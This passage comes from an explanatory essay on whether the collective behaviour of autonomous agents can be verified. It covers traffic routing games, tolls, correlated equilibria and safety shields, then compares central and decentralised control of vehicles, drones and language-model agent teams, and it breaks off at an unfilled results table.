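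Agents can also fail to spread out when they choose repeatedly and learn the results. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) tested AI agents that chose between two roads in each round. When a message included a warning, most agents stayed on one road and left the other almost empty. After 30 rounds, the experimenters replaced this message with plain numerical reports. In the next round, 96% to 100% of the agents took the road that had been almost empty, and trips took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then became smaller, and trips in rounds 36 to 50 averaged 67 to 74 minutes. When the experimenters instead switched from numerical reports to the warning message, no agent took the recommended road in the first round, and average travel times later stayed between 91 and 96 minutes. The wording of a message can therefore determine whether identical agents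 spread out, which a model of the roads alone would not show.

Drivers who can change their route along the way may never arrive. In *Dynamic Flows with Adaptive Route Choice*, Graf, Harks and Sering (2018) model traffic as a fluid that queues at bottlenecks and always follows a currently shortest path. They prove that if all traffic has the same destination and the inflow eventually stops, every driver arrives in finite time. With several destinations, they construct a network in which some traffic drives in circles forever. "Everyone eventually arrives" is a liveness property, so the first result guarantees liveness for a class of networks without a central controller.

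*The Price of Anarchy for Instantaneous Dynamic Equilibria* (2020) adds explicit limits for traffic with a single destination. The time until the last driver arrives grows at most in proportion to the amount of traffic, and the total travel time grows at most roughly with the square of that amount. Both limits also depend on the lengths and capacities of the roads.

Ismaili (2017), in *Routing Games over Time with FIFO policy*, found that individual cars that follow GPS navigation and keep recomputing the shortest path can also drive in circles forever. In the worst case, the ratio of their travel time to that of coordinated cars grows at least in proportion to the number of places in the network plus the number of cars.

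Traffic can also settle in a bad state. In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) model two routes with limited capacity, where some drivers follow an app and the others keep to fixed preferences. They prove that traffic converges to the same equilibrium wherever it starts. This doesn't contradict Varga's theorems, because the model treats traffic as a continuous flow, and the share of drivers on each route adjusts smoothly to current conditions with no reporting delay.

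But at this equilibrium, some drivers may be unable to enter either route, even if the two routes together have enough capacity for everyone. Suppose each route can take 1,000 cars per hour, and 1,800 cars arrive per hour. If 60% choose the first route, 1,080 cars try to enter it each hour, so the queue at its entrance grows by 80 cars an hour while the second route has room for 280 more. In this model, the app's travel times don't include the wait at the entrance, so the queue doesn't make the first route less attractive. Toso and colleagues find that this inefficiency is likely when many drivers use the app and follow it closely.

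Whether live data improves traffic therefore depends on what the cars are told and how they react. Jalota, Paccagnan and colleagues (2021), in *Online Traffic Routing*, report that sending each driver along the currently best route has often increased congestion. By contrast, Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, prove that one class of traffic information produces a unique, stable equilibrium without congestion, and that traffic never becomes congested on the way there. In their model, as in Varga's, traffic and route choices change at the same time.

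### What the theorems prove

Varga's three theorems refute any claim that cars following live data are safe from these problems in every network. They don't show that the problems occur in a particular city, or that nobody can check whether they do. His proof for Braess's network is a successful check that covers every traffic density.

A computer can often check a given network too. If the streams are constant, the cars' program is known, travel times are rounded to whole time steps, and queues can't grow without limit, the traffic can be in only finitely many states. If nothing is random, the traffic must eventually repeat itself, so the computer can simulate it until then and record the longest travel time. If chance decides which of two cars enters a road first, the computer has to follow both possibilities, as in ordinary model checking. State explosion may make this impractical for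 a whole city.

Similar results hold for rational drivers. In Ismaili's model, once every car has chosen its route, a program can compute all arrival times in polynomial time. Checking whether these routes form an equilibrium is coNP-complete. Whether any equilibrium exists is also decidable, but it is harder to determine because the program has to search for a set of routes and then check that no driver would gain by changing route.

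Some networks have no equilibrium even if every driver knows everything. Ismaili gives an example in which two drivers each choose between the same two paths and the other cars have no choice. If the two drivers choose the same path, the first needs 12 time steps and the second 13. If they choose different paths, the first needs 13 and the second 12, so one of them always gains by switching. Finding a car's best route is also hard, even approximately, so it is doubtful that real drivers or their software would choose the routes an equilibrium requires.

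Varga's theorems also apply only to particular programs, not to selfish cars in general. In the example with the main road and the side road, a car that enters at minute 25 takes the side road and reaches the junction in 10 minutes. The main road would take only 8, because no car has entered it for six minutes, but the latest report still gives 12. A selfish car with a better prediction would take the main road. The theorems therefore do not establish what selfish cars could achieve with better programs.

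## Changing rules, payments or information instead of taking control

Better programs might avoid some of the problems that Varga found, but a road authority can't write the carmakers' programs. It can put up a traffic light, charge a toll or block a dangerous action. These measures leave the decisions with the agents, and each one, if enforced, makes certain properties provable.

### A shared signal

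Suppose someone installs a traffic light at the narrow road. Whenever two cars meet, it shows green to one and red to the other, with equal chances for each. If both cars obey the light in the one-shot game, each gets 2 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 1.5. In the equilibrium where each car chooses at random independently, each gets an average of only 2/3.

Neither car gains by disobeying if the other obeys. A car that sees green knows that the other will wait, so waiting too would lower its payoff from 2 to 0. A car that sees red knows that the other will go, so going would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.

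The light produces a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A random device draws a joint action and tells each agent its own part. This is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, after hearing its part, could do better on average by doing something else while the others follow theirs. The condition is stricter than for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which only requires that no agent could do better on average by choosing to deviate before hearing its part.

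On the narrow road, the definition comes down to a few inequalities. If the device tells A to go, going earns 2 whenever B waits, and waiting would earn 1 whenever B goes. If it tells A to wait, waiting earns 1 whenever B goes, and going would earn 2 whenever B waits. With A's action written first, A follows the device if

2 · p(go, wait) ≥ p(go, go) and p(wait, go) ≥ 2 · p(wait, wait).

The conditions for B are the same with the roles swapped. The light satisfies them with p(go, wait) = p(wait, go) = 1/2. Some devices that make the cars fail in 5/9 of all meetings also satisfy them, so a guarantee has to specify the signal that the agents will receive.

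With this light, "never blocked" holds as long as both cars see it and obey. But obeying isn't the only equilibrium. If B ignores the light and always goes, A does best to always wait. Traffic law helps because each driver then knows what to expect from the other. It also needs penalties for drivers who would rather run a red light and block the road than give way. Someone must also verify that the light never shows green to both sides, but that is a safety property of one known program.

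Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added correlated equilibria to PRISM-games in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022). One of their examples has three cars at an intersection, where car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3. A car gets 5 for proceeding safely and −5 for yielding, but −10 if all three yield. The penalty for a crash is 100 or 1,000. In the equilibrium with the highest total, car 2 always yields, and the payoffs are 5, −5 and 5. The fairest Nash equilibrium is much worse, because the cars nearly always yield and each averages between −9 and −10. If a signal gives priority to car 2 half the time and to cars 1 and 3 the other half, each car averages 0. This is fairer than always making car 2 yield, but it lowers the total from 5 to 0.

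Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute. Their conditions are linear inequalities, so linear programming, a standard method, finds the best equilibrium. To find the best Nash equilibrium of three or more agents, the tool has to search through every combination of actions that the agents might mix. In one random game with three agents and four actions each, this took 598.5 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for the best correlated equilibrium. With eight agents and two actions each, the Nash search hadn't finished after 30 minutes, while the linear program took 0.3 seconds. The linear program still needs one variable per joint action, so its size also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

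For the ALOHA radio protocol, the tool found a signal that randomly picks the next user to send. All users then take the same time on average, and their total time differs by less than 2% from that of the best equilibrium. In the fairest equilibrium without a signal, two users sometimes send at once and their packets collide. When a system like this runs for many steps, the agents may need a new signal at every step, so somebody has to keep the signalling device running.

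### Tolls

In Pigou's example, everyone takes the short road and needs an hour, although an even split between the two roads would lower the average to 45 minutes. A toll on the short road that drivers dislike as much as half an hour of driving makes the even split the only equilibrium. If a fraction x of the drivers take the short road, taking it is then as bad as driving for x + 1/2 hours, while the wide road still takes one hour. The two are equal at x = 1/2. If more than half of the drivers took the short road, some would do better to switch to the wide road, and if fewer did, some on the wide road would do better to switch to the short one.

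The same idea works in every network with linear travel times ax + b. Let x\* be the traffic on a road under the best plan, and let the toll be ax\*, the delay that one more driver would cause the others. A driver's travel time plus toll on that road is then 2ax\* + b, which is the road's marginal cost. Under the best plan, no route for a trip has a lower marginal cost than the routes in use, so nobody gains by switching.

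The drivers don't gain from the toll itself. In Pigou's example, each still bears a cost of 1, either an hour on the wide road or half an hour on the short road plus the toll. The toll revenue equals the value of the time saved, which averages 15 minutes per driver. If the authority refunds it in equal shares, everyone is better off, and the refund doesn't affect which road they choose.

The authority also has to know how much drivers value their time. If an hour is worth twice as much to them as the authority assumed, the toll deters them only as much as 15 extra minutes of driving would. Three quarters of them then take the short road, and the average time is 48.75 minutes. This is still better than no toll, but a proof that the traffic is optimal would be wrong.

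### Designing payments automatically

A program can also search for suitable payments. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2023) call this equilibrium design in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*. Each agent wants a high long-run average payoff. The designer has a fixed budget and can pay each agent a bonus in each state of the system. The program determines whether some way of spending the budget makes a specification true in at least one equilibrium, or in every equilibrium. In the second case, at least one equilibrium must also exist.

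In one example, two robots carry parcels back and forth between opposite corners of a 3 × 2 grid. Each can pass through either of the two middle squares and earns the same either way. In some equilibria they keep meeting on the same square, which risks a collision. If one robot gets a small bonus for using the lower middle square and the other gets one for using the upper, they use different squares in every equilibrium.

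For specifications in temporal logic, deciding whether suitable payments exist needs only polynomial memory, which puts it in the same complexity class as checking equilibria when the payments are fixed. If the specification is a recurrence formula, the "some equilibrium" version is NP-complete, as it is with fixed payments. The "every equilibrium" version is probably harder. A program can guess the payments, but it must then rule out every equilibrium that violates the specification, and checking whether such an equilibrium exists is itself an NP problem.

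Payments have less influence on agents that put a goal above money. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) studies agents that care first about satisfying a temporal-logic goal and second about keeping their average costs low. No tax can make such an agent give up a goal that it can reach. A driver who must get through at once will pay any fine, so the authority can only influence how the driver gets through.

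They also prove that taxes based on what has happened so far can achieve more than fixed taxes. Suppose an authority wants a car to alternate between two roads. Under a fixed tax, the car always takes the cheaper road, or is indifferent if both cost the same. A history-dependent tax can charge the car whenever it takes the same road twice in a row. It can also tax an agent forever after one violation. This matters because a single fine has no effect on an average over an endless run.

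All these schemes require someone to observe who did what. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a system that records interactions in a tamper-evident log, looks for changes in behaviour, estimates which agents caused them, and changes those agents' rewards or programs. In 87,480 simulation runs, it typically reduced the share of rule-breaking interactions by about 12%. The paper guarantees only that if interventions cost more than an adversary gains, the long-run share of bad interactions stays below some limit under 100%, which could be 99%. This is much weaker than a proof about equilibria. The cost also includes the supervisor's own computing time and network traffic, which wouldn't deter an adversary.

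### Controlling some of the cars

An authority may be able to direct part of the traffic, such as a taxi fleet. In Pigou's example, suppose it sends a quarter of all drivers along the wide road. Their trip still takes an hour, but the other drivers now need only 45 minutes on the short road, so the average falls from 60 to 48.75 minutes. Controlling a quarter of the drivers achieves three quarters of the possible saving, and controlling half achieves all of it.

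*Altruistic Autonomy*, by Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, examines this for roads shared by human drivers and autonomous cars. In their model, a road's travel time stays constant until the road is full. If more cars enter, a jam forms, and the road carries fewer cars per minute than before. Autonomous cars keep shorter gaps, so a road can carry more of them. Human drivers take the fastest route, while users of autonomous cars may accept a somewhat slower one, for example in return for a cheaper ride.

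They illustrate this with two routes in Los Angeles. Coldwater Canyon takes 25 minutes without congestion and the 405 freeway takes 30. If Coldwater can't carry everyone, selfish drivers crowd onto it until it takes 30 minutes too. If users of autonomous cars accept trips up to 20% longer than the fastest, a planner can send enough of them along the 405 to keep Coldwater clear. Trips on Coldwater then take 25 minutes, and those on the 405 still take 30.

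In theory, there is no limit to how much a little altruism can shorten trips. Suppose three roads take 10, 11 and 100 minutes when clear. The human drivers exactly fill the first road and the autonomous cars exactly fill the second. If the autonomous cars accept a trip 10% longer than the fastest, no trip takes more than 11 minutes. If everyone is selfish, cars leave the second road for the first until both take equally long, which happens only once the first road is jammed. A jammed road carries fewer cars, and in Bıyık and colleagues' construction the two roads can no longer carry everyone. The rest have to take the third road, and jams grow on the other two until every trip takes 100 minutes.

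The team also simulated two networks. Dividing the total travel times by the number of cars gives these average trips:

| Network | A bad selfish equilibrium | The best selfish equilibrium | The best equilibrium with altruistic cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads | 495 seconds | 226 seconds | 114 seconds |
| Four roads | 374 seconds | 125 seconds | 104 seconds |

The altruistic cars accepted trips up to 2.5 times as long as the fastest in the first network and 1.5 times in the second. With four roads, most of the improvement comes from moving between two selfish equilibria, which requires no altruism. Bıyık and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for computing the best equilibria, but do not show how to move traffic from one equilibrium to another. Their results cover only parallel roads between two places. A guarantee of this kind also requires a fleet operator that makes its cars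 follow the assigned routes and a correct estimate of how much delay their users accept.

### Certified honesty

Verifying that a car reports its route truthfully, as Varga wants carmakers to certify, is much easier than verifying that traffic will flow smoothly. The proof concerns one known program, and the verifier only has to show that the program always reports the route the car has chosen, regardless of how the car chose it. If the reporting code is separate from the rest of the software, an update to the route planner doesn't require a new proof.

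An independent body should check the certificates, because a carmaker could profit if its cars misled others. Honest reports don't solve the problem of cars that decide at the same moment. Cars could instead form coalitions that agree on routes, but Varga notes that an authority would still have to enforce the agreement if a member could gain by breaking it.

Rules can sometimes make honesty the best choice, so that nobody has to certify that the agents are honest. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 90 to one bidder and the highest other bid is 65. Every bid above 65 wins the item for 65, and a lower bid gives up a profit of 25. If the highest other bid is 95, the bidder can only win by overpaying. Bidding 90 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. The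 auctioneer must keep the bids secret and charge the winner the second-highest bid.

### Filters that block unsafe actions

Shields, the filters that override unsafe actions while a system runs, can be central or separate for each agent. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) describes a central filter that checks all agents' chosen actions before they take effect. On the narrow road, it would allow every joint action except (go, go), which it would change by making one car wait. "Never blocked" then holds regardless of the cars' goals or how badly they have learned to drive, as long as neither can bypass the filter.

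A program can build such a filter with the elimination algorithm that computes which states a coalition can keep safe. The filter then allows only joint actions that lead to one of these states. Blocking only actions that cause immediate harm would not be enough, because a car that is driving too fast to stop may have no safe action left. The model can be coarse as long as it covers everything relevant to safety, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Garg and colleagues describe work that increased the number of robots a method could handle from two to four by building separate filters for different parts of a grid.

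Agents that can't communicate with a central filter each need their own filter. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises an earlier way to split a central filter among the agents. A program starts with one safe joint action in each state and then allows each agent more actions, provided that every combination of allowed actions is still safe.

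On the narrow road, the method could start by allowing only (wait, wait) while the cars face each other. It can also let A go, because B only waits. It can't then let B go, because that would make (go, go) possible. B therefore has to wait until A is through, even if A never moves. The separate filters are stricter than a central filter, which would let B go whenever A waits.

The 2026 paper instead looks for sets of rules, one per agent, that together guarantee the safety property. For example, a rule that A waits until B is through keeps the narrow road clear, and so does the reverse rule. The program proves in advance that each set of rules is safe, and the agents learn which set gives the best results. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds filters for agents that see only part of their surroundings. In its experiments,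 the better of two filters prevented all collisions while the agents still reached many of their targets.

Separate filters can still reduce performance. Garg and colleagues cite a comparison in which robots with a central safe controller completed more tasks than robots that considered only pairs. Checking only pairs can also miss conflicts among three robots. Many filters for individual robots assume that the others run a filter too. If some don't, the designer needs a version that assumes the worst about them, which is usually more cautious.

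### Why a filter can't ensure that something good happens

A filter can stop the action that would violate a safety property. No single action violates a liveness property, because two cars that have waited for a thousand steps could still pass at the next one. A filter that only blocks violations therefore never intervenes.

Filters can cause deadlocks. Suppose a filter makes both cars wait whenever both try to go. If the cars run the same program without random choices, they will try again at the same moment, and the filter will stop them every time. Breaking ties in favour of one car fixes this case, but only because these cars keep trying to go. Garg and colleagues list guaranteeing both safety and deadlock resolution as an open problem, especially for robots that see only part of the system.

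A designer can replace the liveness property with a deadline. "Both cars pass within ten steps" is a safety property, because any failure is visible after ten steps. To enforce it, the filter has to order a car to go when time is running out. This works if the filter controls both cars, but if it controls only A, B might go at the same moment and block the road. By giving such orders, the filter also takes over part of the agents' decisions and begins to act like a central controller.

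### Checking negotiations between language models

Language-model agents now negotiate for different owners. Many use Agent2Agent, a protocol Google announced in 2025, which specifies how messages travel but not which offers are allowed. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) placed a filter between such agents. The filter returns messages that break a rule to the sender, such as a bid that becomes visible before the auction closes. It flags but still delivers messages that are allowed but look like mistakes, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one.

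In the first task, two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The best division gives each agent all of the good it values more, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the best total. Pairs of agents running the same model negotiated in free conversation, under formal rules, or under formal rules with the filter. Each condition had 30 trials per model. Efficiency is the total value of the division the agents agreed on, as a share of the best total.

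| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules and filter | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
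| Llama 4 Scout | Rules and filter | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

In free conversation, the agents did little better than an even split. The 90% success rate for Llama 3.1 8B is probably too low, because the transcripts showed that two of its three apparent failures were agreements the software missed. The filter made this model's results more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that it did so for both models, but the difference for Llama 4 Scout is too small to establish with 30 trials.

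The second task was a second-price auction with three bidders, again with 30 trials per model. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors were harmless because the next bidder valued the item at 65. If another bidder had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost. The theory proves that honest bidding is the best strategy, but it can't guarantee that a model will bid honestly. The filter can't check this either, because it has no access to the bidders' true values.

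In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves, and they reached agreement in only one of 24 attempts. The software gave the agents the same instructions in every condition, so the result is not evidence about the filter. Both models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may negotiate differently.

Albayaydh and Zhao's filter can enforce safety properties of the messages themselves, for example that no agent changes the deadline or that the winner of an auction pays the right price. They point out that it misses manipulation that stays within the rules, such as a misleading argument attached to a valid offer. Whoever runs the filter must see every message, and the agents must have no other channel for making deals.

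## Deciding whether central control is needed

A central controller is a single decision-maker whose commands determine what every agent does. Varga sketches one for cars. Each part of a city would have a control authority. A car would check in when it entered the area, and the authority would tell it the exact route to its destination, much as airports direct aircraft on the ground.

The argument for such a controller has four premises:

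1. Somebody should verify the wanted collective behaviour, such as close-to-optimal traffic.
2. Nobody can verify it for non-cooperative agents.
3. A control authority is a centralised system, so the usual verification methods apply to it.
4. No other approach would ensure the behaviour.

Varga concludes that if nobody can verify the wanted behaviour, central control is the only viable approach. He hopes for a middle way, in which cars share their planned routes but still choose for themselves.

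### What a controller would add

On the narrow road, a controller can tell A to go and B to wait, so the cars can't follow different equilibria. It can also aim for the lowest total cost, which selfish drivers may not reach even in their best equilibrium.

A controller also replaces simultaneous decisions with a single one. When two cars arrive together in Varga's example with forecasts, a controller would send one along each road instead of letting both choose the second road. It has each car's route as soon as it assigns it, so it doesn't depend on the outdated reports that mislead cars in the online routing game.

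Finally, a controller that receives every agent's observations avoids the undecidable problems that arise when teammates see different things.

### Whether verification has really failed

Whether a proof is needed depends on the property. A permanently blocked road is bad enough to justify one, but trips 0.4% longer than without live data, as in Varga's version of Braess's network, hardly justify controlling every car centrally. Nobody has verified the traffic that human drivers produce either, and a city could introduce autonomous cars gradually and measure the effect.

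Whether the behaviour can be verified also depends on what counts as "close to optimal". If a total travel time at most a third above the optimum is good enough, the 4/3 theorem already guarantees it without a controller for steady traffic with linear travel times. Varga's counterexamples are a reason for a city to check its own network, but they don't by themselves justify installing a controller.

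If a check does fail, a controller helps in some cases and not in others:

| Why the check failed | When a controller helps |
|---|---|
| Some run breaks the property | If its commands can prevent that run |
| The problem is undecidable because the agents see different things | If all their observations reach the controller in time |
| The problem is undecidable because the group can have any size | Not by itself, since the controller's program must then handle any number of agents |
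| The check takes too much computation | If the controller restricts what can happen, as a platoon leader does by handling one request at a time |

### Verifying the controller and verifying the group

A proof about the controller's program applies to the cars' behavior only if they follow the controller's instructions. If the controller signals A to go and B to wait, but B goes anyway, the cars block the road even though the controller has met its specification.

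The authority therefore needs every car to run software that follows its commands. But if it can compel carmakers to install such software, it can also compel them to install a fixed rule such as "the car going uphill passes first". The cars then run known programs, so a verifier can check the group without a controller. The centralised system is verifiable mainly because the authority knows what every car will do, and it can often know this without giving commands. A controller is necessary only if no fixed rule achieves the property, for example because the best route for one car depends on traffic elsewhere in the city.

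If agents might disobey the authority, it matters how much they would gain by doing so. On the narrow road, neither car would gain, because the commands form an equilibrium. In Braess's network, the plan with the lowest average travel time sends only 500 of the 4,000 drivers along the new road. Any one of the others could save more than 22 minutes by switching to it. If 500 of them switch, the average rises from 64.7 to 65 minutes.

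A barrier across the new road would also bring the average travel time to 65 minutes, only 0.3 minutes longer than with the controller. The controller's advantage disappears if one in seven of the drivers on the slower routes disobeys. Central control is therefore not the only way to get close to the optimum in this network.

A controller that directs only some of the vehicles can increase everyone's total travel time even when it tries to minimise it. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, give conditions under which such a controller lowers total travel time, raises it or leaves it unchanged.

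Controlling only some of the cars can raise the total travel time. Suppose the connecting road in Braess's network takes 25 minutes instead of none. If the 4,000 drivers split evenly between the outer routes, all three routes take 65 minutes. A bypass always takes 70 minutes, so selfish drivers ignore it. A controller directs 1,000 of the cars and wrongly assumes that the human drivers will keep their routes. It moves its cars to the bypass, because each would lose 5 minutes but save the others 20 minutes in total. The human drivers react by using the connecting road until both bottlenecks are as full as before. They again need 65 minutes while the controlled cars need 70, so the average rises from 65 to 66.25 minutes.

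Yi and Wei also prove that the fleet can reach its equilibrium without central control. If travel times are convex, meaning that each additional car adds at least as much delay as the one before, the result is the same when each autonomous car chooses the route that adds least to total travel time. The result here therefore depends on the cars' goals rather than on who controls them.

Varga's proposal also involves more than one controller. Each authority is responsible for its own territory, and cars drive from one to the next, so the authorities also form a collective. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (2021) studies a similar situation, in which several operators guide different shares of the traffic and each minimises the travel time of its own vehicles. This makes the operators players in a new game. The game has an essentially unique equilibrium,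 so they don't have to choose between good and bad ones, but total travel time may still be longer than at the optimum.

### What it takes to compute the best plan

If traffic behaves like a fluid and travel times are linear, the best plan is easy to compute, because total travel time is a convex function that standard methods can minimize. Planning is much harder when individual agents have to avoid each other. In multi-agent path finding, the planner must bring every agent from its start to its goal on a map without collisions. A robot on a grid can move in four directions or wait, so 20 robots have about 95 trillion combinations of moves at each step.

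*On the Tour Towards DPLL(MAPF) and Beyond* (Surynek, 2019) reports that a program can find a collision-free plan in polynomial time if one exists. Most practical methods take time at most proportional to the cube of the number of places on the map. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, whether "best" means the lowest total travel time or the earliest arrival of the last agent. These two aims can conflict, and *A Summary of Adaptation of Techniques from Search-based Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018) gives a case in which no plan achieves both.

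Geft and Halperin (2022), in *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding*, prove that minimising the total distance agents travel is NP-hard even on a square grid with several empty cells. On maps with one-way connections, like many city streets, even deciding whether any plan exists is NP-hard, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs* (2019).

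These are worst-case results, and many real instances are easier. But a controller for a large group will often have to settle for a good plan rather than an optimal one. The claim that the resulting traffic is close to optimal then needs a proof, just as it does for selfish cars. Varga gives no such proof for the control authority.

Safety is easier, because a program can check a proposed plan by comparing the agents' positions at every step. This works even if the planner is too complicated to verify. A small verified checker rejects any plan that contains a collision, and the agents wait for another one.

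In *Decentralized, Self-organizing, Potential field-based Control for Individually-motivated, Mobile Agents*, Masoud (2016) argues that almost all central planning problems for groups are PSPACE-complete, and that the computation needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of agents. This is too sweeping, because just finding a collision-free plan often takes only polynomial time. Masoud's alternative is another example of a guarantee without a central controller. One part of each robot's program steers it towards its target as if it were alone. Another part takes over when another robot comes close, and fades out once the conflict is over. The robots observe their neighbours but don't communicate.

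Masoud proves that this method brings every robot safely to its target under a mild condition on the shape of the workspace, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of robots. The proof requires all robots to run the program, and it doesn't guarantee short routes.

### Acceptance, failures and accountability

Varga raises three objections to a control authority without giving evidence for them: passengers may reject commands that make them worse off to benefit others, a single authority is a reliability risk, and it could become a bottleneck.

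Braess's network shows why drivers might object to the plan with the lowest average travel time. Compared with closing the new road, that plan makes 3,500 drivers' trips 2.5 minutes longer so that 500 drivers' trips can be 20 minutes shorter. The controller could let drivers take turns on the fast route, but they would have to trust it to count the turns correctly.

Central control can be unreliable because one error by the planner can affect every agent. *DynaHMRC* (2026) compares centralised and decentralised methods of using language models to coordinate teams of different robots. In one failure of the centralised method, the planner misjudged how far the task had progressed. All the robots then stood idle, and the team was slow to resume its search for a missing object. The decentralised method, which combined each robot's own planning with occasional coordination across the team, performed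 better overall.

A fallback for lost connections can create new conflicts. Suppose the controller tells A to go, but B has lost its connection and follows the rule "the car going uphill passes first". If B is going uphill, the cars block the road. If the rule is instead to wait for a command, the road stays clear, but B may never move. The proof therefore has to account for lost messages.

Backup copies make a central controller more reliable, but they have to agree with each other. If one copy may behave arbitrarily and messages are unsigned, agreement requires at least four copies (Pease, Shostak and Lamport). A reliable central controller may therefore be a group too, although one whose programs are known.

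A central controller would not necessarily be a bottleneck. Ten agents need ten channels to a controller, but 45 if every pair communicates directly. But the controller has to handle every message, so all the agents wait if it is slow.

Varga doesn't discuss who would hold the authority to account. Its operator may have its own interests, such as faster trips for its paying customers. Even an impartial operator has to choose between goals, such as a low average travel time and equal trips for everyone. A proof that the controller meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is fair.

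An independent body could check a record of the operator's commands for any that were unsafe. Checking whether the routes were close to optimal would be much harder, because the body would have to know the optimum. The operator should therefore commit to a standard that outsiders can compute, for example that no trip takes longer than it would under a published rule.

### Climate control with a market and with global data

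*Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011) simulates a building in which 100 offices share a pipe of cold air. Each office can use at most half of the cooling power that reaches it, and the rest flows on to the next. The paper uses the standard deviation to measure how unevenly the offices miss their target temperatures.

With unlimited cold air, independent controllers that used only their own office's temperature kept it within 0.06°C of the target. When cold air was scarce, the offices near the inlet took what they needed, leaving too little for those at the far end. In an earlier design by Huberman and Clearwater, software agents for the offices traded cooling power in an auction, which reduced the standard deviation by at least a factor of ten.

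Ygge and Akkermans then removed parts of the market to see which ones mattered. The design worked just as well without money, and without any link between temperatures and prices. It worked about ten times better without the auction, though partly because the performance measure ignored the average temperature. The market had outperformed the independent controllers because every agent had access to the average temperature of all the offices before it made a bid. Conventional controllers given the same information also did about ten times better than the original market.

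They also designed a market in which each agent uses only local data. Suppose the agents for three offices want to change their cooling by +3, +1 and −1 units, but the total must stay the same. Each agent tells an auctioneer how much it would buy or sell at every price. As the price rises, all three ask for less, and the auctioneer finds the price at which the changes add up to zero. Each office ends up with one unit less than its agent wanted, so the changes are +2, 0 and −2. A controller with global data gets the same result by subtracting the average requested change, 1, from each request. The researchers prove that the two methods are equivalent if all offices respond equally to cooling and none reaches its limits.

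The comparison suggests that a controller's advantage can come from its information, and that agents can sometimes get the same benefit by exchanging prices. But the market still needs a working auctioneer and honest reports from the agents. If the first office's agent falsely reported a demand of 6 units instead of 3, the office would get 4 units instead of 2. Ygge and Akkermans suggest charging tenants for the energy they use, which would make such false reports expensive.

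### Drones over Vienna

Varga's airport comparison is about aircraft that follow a controller's instructions. Veytia, Badea and colleagues, in *Metropolis II*, tested how much central control crowded airspace needs, using simulated delivery drones over Vienna. They compared three systems at five traffic levels, from an average of 1,660 aircraft to 8,290:

- In the centralised system, one authority planned every flight before take-off. It gave each flight an altitude layer and delayed some departures to avoid the remaining conflicts. The drones did not avoid each other in the air.
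- In the decentralised system, nobody separated the flights in advance. The drones changed speed or altitude when they were about to come too close.
- The hybrid system planned flights centrally and also let drones avoid each other.

An intrusion occurred when two aircraft were less than 32 metres apart horizontally and less than 25 feet apart vertically. The decentralised system had up to ten times as many predicted intrusions as the other two, but its drones resolved most of them. The centralised and decentralised systems had similar numbers of actual intrusions, except at the highest traffic level, where the decentralised system had slightly more. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air-traffic research, concluded that the degree of centralisation was not a main factor in safety.

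The hybrid system had the fewest intrusions, but its flights were longer and had more delays. Some of its safety advantage came from a different airspace layout, which sent traffic around the city centre and roughly halved the density there. With density taken into account, the hybrid system was still the safest, but by a smaller margin.

These simulation results don't prove that any of the systems is safe, but they do show that a central plan made before take-off is not enough to keep aircraft apart. Real air traffic control doesn't rely on commands alone either, since airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that work independently of the controller.

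### Teams of AI agents

Several recent experiments compare centralised and decentralised teams of language-model agents. The agents in each team share a task, so the results are evidence about errors and delays but not about conflicting interests.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents 20 small programming jobs. In some teams the experimenters assigned the jobs in advance, and in others the agents chose for themselves. The median number of failed tests was 4 with assigned jobs and 19 without. Agents that chose their own jobs overwrote each other's files or started jobs before the necessary parts were ready. The median team with assigned jobs worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, and the median self-organised team worked 0.88 times as fast.

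Self-organised teams coped better with slow members, because other agents could take over unfinished jobs. The slowest agent's median delay was 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds in teams with fixed assignments. The experiment probably overstates how well central control works, because the experimenters made the assignments instead of a leader that could make mistakes.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested teams whose agents reported only to a leader, and decentralised teams whose agents all discussed the task with each other. The table shows average success rates for five kinds of task.

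| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
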